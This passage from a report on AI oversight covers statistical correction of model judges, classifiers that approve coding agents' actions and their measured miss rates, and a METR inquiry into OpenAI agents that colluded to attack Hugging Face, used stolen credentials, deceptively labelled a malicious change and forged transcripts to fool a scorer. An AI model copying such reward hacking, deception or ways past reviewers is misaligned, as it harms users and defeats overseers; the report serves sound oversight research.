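where n is the 400 outputs in the sample and N is the other 9,600. The difference between judge and human is 1 for each of the 18 false alarms, −1 for each of the 8 misses and 0 for the other 374 outputs, which gives a variance of 0.064. The judge's own verdicts have a variance of 0.105. The total is 0.064/400 + 0.105/9,600, or about 0.00017, and the margin is 2.6 points. People would have had to grade about 520 outputs to do equally well without the judge.

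A later refinement, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human verdicts. The best λ is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here it is 0.59, which gives an estimate of 9.7% with a margin of 2.2 points, as precise as 720 human verdicts alone. About 220 human verdicts plus the judge would be as precise as 400 without it.

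A bad judge does little harm to this method, because λ moves towards 0 and the estimate then relies mainly on the human verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. For a single system with its own random validation sample, there seems to be little reason to prefer the older formula.

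The method needs the validation sample and the remaining outputs to come from the same population. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge's verdicts also must not depend on the human labels in the sample. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the 400 human verdicts, the judge will look better on those 400 than on the other 9,600, and the correction will be too small. The developer should tune the prompt on separate labels. Even when used properly, the method can be inaccurate with a very weak judge. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true 4.8.

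### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's outputs are, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice as many labels used alone, however many outputs the judge grades. A judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, and ρ² is at most 0.5 for such a judge.

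Suppose a system fails on 10% of its outputs and the judge is also wrong on 10% of them. With that error rate, the judge is most useful if it catches every failure and mistakenly flags an equal number of good outputs. It then flags 20% of outputs, and half of its flags are right. Running it on millions of outputs would establish the 20% precisely, but only people can establish what share of the flags are right. This limits the gain, because a random sample of 400 outputs would contain only about 80 flagged ones for people to check. The margin of error on the estimated failure rate would be 2.2 points instead of 2.9, the same as from 720 human labels without the judge. If failures and judge errors become rarer together, the gain approaches a factor of two without reaching it. The gain is smaller if the judge misses some failures, and a judge that passes everything saves no labels.

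The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge that is right at least half the time, and a human sample drawn uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, though only for prediction-powered inference. They also show that the limit is 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many errors as the system, with ε at most 1. In the running example the judge made 26 errors and the system 40, so the limit is about 3.1. The actual gain was lower, at 1.8, because the limit is a best case.

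This is a problem for safety testing, where failures are often rare. If a system fails 1% of the time, a judge must agree with people on more than 99% of its outputs to avoid the factor-of-two limit.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the largest possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, even when GPT-4 judged somewhat weaker models. The only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are from 2024 and earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

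Tasks that are much easier to check than to do offer the most promising way around the limit. A judge with a reference solution, like the one for German law exams, may be more reliable than the systems it marks. Choosing which outputs people grade can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the outputs into groups and correcting each one separately still rarely gained more than a factor of two for the strongest systems. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the human labels needed by 32.5%, but it measured how well a judge agrees with people, not how often a system fails.

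### Testing against a limit, and bounding the judge's errors

Often the exact failure rate matters less than whether it is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags. Suppose a company will accept a system only if it fails less than 11% of the time. If the system failed exactly 11% of the time, a judge with the error rates in the example would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.11, or 13.25%, of its outputs. The judge flagged 12%, which is below that limit, so the system looks acceptable.

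Whether it really is depends on how well the company knows the judge's error rates. If it knew them exactly and accepted a 5% risk of approving a system at the limit, any flag rate below 12.7% would pass. With error rates estimated from only 400 human labels, the flag rate has to be below 11.1%, and the system fails the test. Feng and colleagues found this kind of gap for every practical method they tried. Their own test is less likely to approve a good system than tests based on prediction-powered inference, but it shows what causes the uncertainty. Here nearly two-thirds comes from the false alarm rate, so the company would benefit most from having people grade more outputs that turn out not to be failures.

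*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) deals with scarce labels by ruling out implausible error rates. Its method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that together make all the observed verdicts most probable, but restricts the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate to 75% intervals. In the running example, these would be roughly 71% to 86% for sensitivity and 4% to 7% for false alarms. The restriction makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if a true rate is outside its interval.

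The bounds come from the same human labels as everything else, so they don't add new information about the judge. The method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9%. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction has the same effect as adding about 40% more labels. This helps, but even a biased method still needs a substantial human sample.

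### Escalating the doubtful cases

A corrected average doesn't show which of the 9,600 ungraded outputs are failures. Someone who has to act on each output needs to know when to trust the judge and when to escalate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold set from a validation sample.

Suppose the goal is at least 90% agreement with people on the cases that the judge decides. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge and people disagree on cases above it. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, set so that a higher rate would have less than a 10% chance of producing so few disagreements. If the limit is within 10%, the procedure lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.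 With 400 validated cases, the results might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The threshold would be 0.90, and the judge would decide about half of the cases. At 0.85 the observed disagreement is still below 10%, but that could be luck. The procedure guarantees that, in at least 90% of possible validation samples, the chosen threshold is one at which the judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides.

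Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, using a chain of three models that ran from cheapest to most expensive. With a target of 90% agreement and 500 validation cases, the method reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials and decided 55.7% of the cases. GPT-4 Turbo never reached the target when it had to decide every case. Because it was overconfident, it reached the target in only 42% of trials even when it decided only the cases where its stated probability was at least 90%. To measure confidence better, Jung and colleagues prompted each model five times with example verdicts from different people and averaged the answers.

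The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the validation sample. Suppose that, above the confidence threshold, the judge agrees with people on 97% of everyday questions but only 80% of legal ones. If a tenth of the validated cases are legal, overall agreement is about 95%. If half of later cases are legal, it falls to 88.5%, although the judge is as confident as before. The cases that the judge escalates won't reveal this drop, so people have to keep checking a random sample of the cases it was confident about.

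A guarantee about agreement doesn't limit missed failures either. All 13 disagreements at the table's 0.90 threshold could be failures that the judge passed. An overseer can apply the same calculation to failures alone, but the upper limit on the judge's miss rate would still be 5.6% if it caught all 40 failures in a sample.

Evaluators should not estimate a system's failure rate from only the cases the judge decided. Dorner and colleagues warn that if a judge abstains more often where a system does badly, the remaining cases will make the system look better than it is.

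### What a judge's verdicts cannot reveal

Without any human verdicts, a model judge's flag rate of 12% is compatible with almost any failure rate. If the judge is perfect, 12% of outputs are failures. If it misses 40% of failures but raises no false alarms, 20% are failures. If it wrongly flags 12% of acceptable outputs, the system may never fail. More verdicts from the same judge would only make the estimate of its flag rate more precise.

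With three judges, it is sometimes possible to estimate error rates without any human verdicts. Three pass-or-fail verdicts on an output can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations supply seven independent numbers. That is enough to solve for the failure rate and the judges' six error rates, but only if their mistakes are independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes this condition by requiring independence only among cases with similar observable features, such as difficulty. A method without human labels would be most valuable where nobody can obtain the original judge's verdicts, as with the wishes of an unconscious patient. But models trained on similar text may well share misconceptions, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The paper recommends human validation where independence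 is doubtful.

Comparisons between answers have the same problem. Suppose a judge's choices imply that an elaborate answer is two points better than a plain one. It may really be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and the judge may give two points for elaborate wording. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can never separate the two. In their model, the odds of preferring answer a to answer b depend on

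θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b)

where θ is quality, x is a feature such as elaborateness and c is the judge's bias towards it. Adding any amount δ times x to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. (A preference for whichever answer comes first is different, because a tester can show the same pair in both orders.)

Software that fits this model still produces an estimate of bias, but the estimate depends on a built-in assumption that elaborate answers are on average no better than plain ones. When Xu and colleagues designed their test so that this assumption held, the correction helped several cheap judges find the best answers. The share of the top five answers that Llama 3.1 8B found rose from 50% to 82%. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%. It also made results worse once the correlation between quality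 and elaborateness exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

One remedy is to show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them must be bias, but this method requires control over how the answers are written. The other remedy is to have people score ten or more of the answers and apply the correction only if it brings the judge's ranking closer to theirs. In 6,000 trial decisions, this check never led to accepting a correction that should have been rejected, although Xu and colleagues claim only that the true rate of such mistakes is at most 6%.

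## Classifiers that approve an agent's actions in place of the user

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software by itself, changing files, running commands and using the internet. It acts on the programmer's computer, often with the programmer's passwords, so a mistake can delete work or publish secrets. The usual safeguard was to make the agent ask the user first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to request approval for every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

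The original overseer here is the user, who is present, knows the project and has the authority to decide, but may not be paying attention. People who have to approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That number by itself is weak evidence of fatigue. Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly everything. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they object when a prompt gives them something to think about. But they may also reject a plan because they want a different feature.

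The permissions users grant in advance are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

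OpenAI found similar habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent approval requests make people less safe, because they respond by switching to full access, writing overly broad rules or approving commands they don't understand. Without an automated reviewer, many users would realistically have had no reviewer at all.

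### What gets reviewed and what happens after a refusal

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a language model that approves or refuses an agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI launched Auto-review in April. The table draws on Anthropic's current documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
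| Runs without review | Reading files, most edits inside the project, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Goes to the reviewer | Most other actions, including most shell commands and network access | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Reviewer sees | The user's messages, standing project instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
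| After a refusal | The agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way | The agent receives a reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| Control returns to the user | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

A sandbox is a restricted area of the computer. Inside it, Codex can by default read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so there were 3 interruptions instead of 720.

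Claude Code's auto mode relies less on a sandbox and more on a two-stage classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first stage as a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reassesses it step by step before deciding. The classifier's instructions cover more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, including destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping a required review. They also tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

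Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that it judges what the agent did, not the agent's argument for doing it. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier became worse at spotting actions that went too far. A version given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

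Without the results, the classifier may lack facts it needs to judge an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier receives the request and the cancellation but not the list, so it may be unable to determine whose job it is. Anthropic knowingly accepts this gap in what Canale calls information. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results and can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does.

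Users can overrule either reviewer, within limits. In auto mode, they have to specify what makes an action dangerous. Telling Claude that it can force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, has no effect unless the user also names the branch. A user can also forbid an action, for example by writing "don't push", and the classifier will block it until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must remain in force.

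The auto mode classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, whatever the user says. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. A substitute introduced because users were careless can therefore have more authority than the user within the session.

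Returning control to the user also works only if somebody is there. Many programmers run Claude Code inside scripts, with nobody to answer a prompt. In that case the refused action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working even after reaching the limit on refusals.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026, and supported the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm that had recruited the testers recorded whether they approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands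 to the classifier.

The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 were allowed by both.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
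| Tester rejects | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier were equally good, the 806 commands that only one of them caught should have split about evenly. Instead, the classifier caught 800 and the testers caught 6, a gap far too large to be luck. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Together they and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

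Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the study's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers did poorly, because they missed about 83% even near the start. Old habits, low stakes and unfamiliar code probably mattered more.

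The study is limited by its low stakes, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, and would also have information that neither a tester nor a classifier has, such as which folder has no backup. The experiment also had no group that was asked to read every command carefully. It compares the classifier with an inattentive user, which is the right comparison for someone who already clicks through prompts. A user who reliably catches more than 89% of dangerous commands would be worse off with the classifier, and the study doesn't show how many such users there are.

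The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test cases where the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 1,053 verdicts are closer to repeated measurements of those few than to 1,053 separate tests. Anthropic also doesn't report how often either judge stopped harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

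All these results come from the company that makes the product, which published them when it announced the change they support. The effect is so large that a modest bias in the design would not reverse it, but independent researchers have not repeated the experiment.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

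These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

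Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and in scripted runs where nobody has chosen a mode. Anthropic still warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

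### What the published error rates measure

OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests that reach it. Trębacz and colleagues measured this rate on requests from OpenAI staff in March 2026 that users had approved. The other 0.9% look like false alarms, but Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of them if users had approved them without reading.

OpenAI had to measure misses on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, such as moving data without permission, weakening security or doing something irreversible, and missed the other 9.7%. The miss rate depends partly on what counts as dangerous. In another synthetic set, where outsiders had planted instructions for the agent, Auto-review refused 99.3% of the most serious actions, but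 the refusal rate fell to 90.2% when the set also included deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that Auto-review judged most of the additional misses too minor to stop, and that its researchers often agreed.

OpenAI also states that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its intentions while pursuing its own goals. One reason is that Auto-review doesn't cover what an agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic tuned its classifier to agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes, because those were the cases it had examples of. Good results on those cases are not evidence of how well the classifier would handle an agent working against its user.

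Anthropic's first error rates for the classifier, from March 2026, show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 10 dangerous actions and 10,000 harmless ones, the filter alone would stop about 9 of the dangerous ones and 850 of the harmless ones. With both stages, those numbers fall to about 8 and 40. Anthropic chose to let through roughly one in ten of the dangerous actions the filter would have caught in order to remove 95% of the false alarms. That is probably the right choice for a tool that people can switch off, but it means the miss rate partly reflects how much interruption users will tolerate.

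The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it took an instruction like "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push that the user had never mentioned. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is better than having no checks but arguably a step back for someone who reads each permission request carefully.

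The classifier has improved since then, at least on some tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project contains unsaved work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

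### Ambiguous requests

In the most critical independent test so far, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing stored files. Some requests name a single target, while others are vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". A fixed policy determines which targets each request covers, and these sit next to similar targets that belong to somebody else or to another system.

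Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in simulated environments and attempted 253 changes. Another Claude model judged whether each change stayed within what the user had authorised. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, not authorised | 27 | 64 | 70.3% missed |
| Reviewed, authorised | 22 | 47 | 31.9% false alarms |
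| Not reviewed, not authorised | 0 | 51 | 100% missed |
| Not reviewed, authorised | 0 | 42 | no false alarms |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had given permission. The 32% is somewhat inflated because the agent retried some blocked restarts one at a time and each retry counted again. The classifier caught 15 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations but only 6 of 84 unauthorised deletions of stored files.

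The 93 unreviewed actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows because a programmer can normally inspect and reverse them later. In the simulation, some of these files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, and the agent edited them directly when it couldn't find the proper command. How serious this gap is depends on how many real projects keep such files. Anthropic's reasoning seems sound for ordinary source code.

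The unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Leaving them out lowers the benchmark's miss rate from 81% to 70%, still 53 points higher. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the test cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the right answer often depends on who owns a job or which system it runs on. Those facts tend to appear in command results, which the classifier doesn't receive. The benchmark also counts any action on an unauthorised target as unsafe, even if it does little damage, whereas somebody at Anthropic had considered each of the 52 oversteps worth refusing or reporting.

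Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that the difference reflects the workload, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. A user who gives precise instructions on a small project should expect a miss rate closer to Anthropic's, while one who tells an agent to tidy up a shared cluster should expect a rate closer to that of Ji and colleagues. In this report's terms, these are different declared populations, and a single miss rate for "dangerous actions" doesn't describe either accurately.

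Even as a stress test, AmPermBench depends heavily on one task, clearing stored files, which supplied 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions. Without that task, the overall miss rate would have been 64% rather than 81%. Auto mode also helped less than its number of blocks might suggest. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks with no permission checks and 42 with auto mode, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the test in April, Anthropic has given the classifier more context and a newer model, so the 81% does not describe the current product.

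### The effects of a command and the permission for it

The current version is hard to test independently. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, notes that Anthropic does not release the classifier's code or offer the classifier separately, so outsiders have to test it from inside Claude Code. OpenAI publishes the code and policy for Auto-review, which makes it easier to inspect, but the tests below did not include it.

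*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work, or an instruction planted in the project, leads to harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks without any approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. This is an imperfect test of the product and mainly tests Anthropic's rules and procedure, because both the agent and the model behind the classifier came from companies other than Anthropic.

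With five systems that judged commands from their text alone, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that such systems fail because they lack information, not because they are too lenient. For example, a command that clears out old build files may delete only those files in one project but source code in another, and a reviewer can't tell which from the command alone because the result depends on the project's settings.

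Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access, records what changed and shows the reviewer a summary. If the reviewer refuses, Caper discards the changes. To measure how much this information helps, Wu and colleagues gave the same model different amounts of it. They used 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the command did damage in one and was harmless in the other.

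| The reviewer receives | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only 4 tasks versus 8. But the predictions remained so uncertain that the reviewer still stopped most harmless commands. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these false alarms. Caper is the researchers' own system, and they ran each task only once. The method can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so the trial run has to be offline.

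Auto-review also has limited coverage. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace, so Codex would not have sent the actions that caused them to its reviewer.

Knowing what a command does doesn't establish whether the user is allowed to run it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be lawful while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after it is withdrawn. The test had 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests, so a reviewer that always approved or always refused would get half of them wrong.

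The eight reviewers tested did not include auto mode or Auto-review. Two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 requests correctly, so some current models can apply permissions accurately when given them in writing. This helps explain the AmPermBench result, where auto mode's classifier had to infer permissions from a vague sentence without seeing who owned what. A third reviewer, Qwen3Guard, approved every lawful request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, because it checks for harmful content and an unauthorised refund contains none.

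A perfect record of stopping forbidden actions can also come from formatting errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, let none of the 80 forbidden requests through when it had to give its findings in a structured format. But in 58 of these cases, the software couldn't read its answer and blocked the request by default. Only 10 of the 80 lawful requests went through. After Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, the model still let no forbidden requests through and approved 71 lawful ones. Blocking when there is no verdict is sensible, and auto mode does the same, but a test that counts every block as a correct refusal overstates how well the reviewer judges requests.

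Adding another reviewer can prevent many wrong approvals, or it can mostly block lawful requests. On 1,215 further requests whose correct answers came from formal access rules, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved 261. Requiring Qwen3.5-27B to agree prevented 260 of these errors but also blocked 8 lawful requests. Qwen3.5-27B made only one wrong approval by itself, and requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree with it prevented that error but blocked 171 more lawful requests. Jing and colleagues warn that users who run into too many false refusals may disable the reviewer or grant broader permissions, as many did in response to the original prompts.

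## AI analysts in place of human investigators

If nothing stops a harmful action in time, someone has to work out afterwards what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such inquiry. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

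The original overseer here is a human investigator who reads the evidence. If the average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could have finished one transcript and most of a second. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to run all 1,300 transcripts through the model in about seven minutes.

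### From transcripts to findings

The agents under investigation had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

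The investigators' main tool was a sweep for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps, read the write-ups and checked selected passages of the transcripts.

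Delegating the reading of transcripts to analysis agents moved the bottleneck to reading the agents' reports, which totaled well over a thousand pages. The investigators did not have time to make much use of the results from three of the twelve sweeps of the full set of transcripts, including the one on evading security checks.

### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of judgement

The investigators could measure the analysis agents' accuracy where a correct answer existed. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the agents helped reconstruct the times from clues such as clock readings. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

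Another test went less well. On the second visit, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, an analysis agent tried to identify who wrote 100 randomly chosen messages. It traced 3 of the 15 messages about the attack to a transcript. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced 6, so the agent had missed at least half of those it could have traced. Its result was still useful, because either number meant that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, in which an agent linked 99 of 100 messages to a likely author.

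The investigators found other errors only by luck or persistence. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

Some of the evidence was also false. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show commands that never ran or results that no command had produced. They did this to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. An early search for deception missed all of these forgeries. A later search for tampering found them in 96 transcripts, about 7%, but still missed the agent that had started the message board. The forgeries METR found were all small, obvious tests. Subtle ones would be harder to find, for human readers too.

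Mistakes of judgement are harder to measure. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the project's owner might have too. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

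Running more sweeps with the same model wouldn't average out this kind of slant, and the slant's overall effect is hard to predict. METR worries that the analysis made the agents' motives look too innocent, but also made their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

The investigators had no protection against an analyst that lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and those agents had knowingly joined in out-of-bounds activity. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them.

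METR argues that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and the reading times above support this. It also says that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. The time constraint is a reason to use AI analysts, but not to believe everything they report.

How reliable a finding is depends on how it was produced. The count of more than 70,000 messages and files comes largely from matching text patterns and decoding files, which others could repeat. The share of agents that showed interest in tampering with their transcripts depends on how strictly the classifier applied the definition: it was at least 20% in the final sweep but around 50% in earlier, looser ones. Claims that something never happened are the most vulnerable to error. The sweep for agents that tried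 to warn a human found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. If such a sweep misses one case in five, and only one agent sent a warning, there is a one in five chance that the sweep missed it.

### Transcripts with known answers

To measure an AI analyst's reliability, testers need transcripts that people have already judged. METR (2025) released a set of these, called MALT, after it began using language models to look for misbehaviour in its own evaluations and had no way to test those models. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, and the published tests use only the reviewed transcripts.

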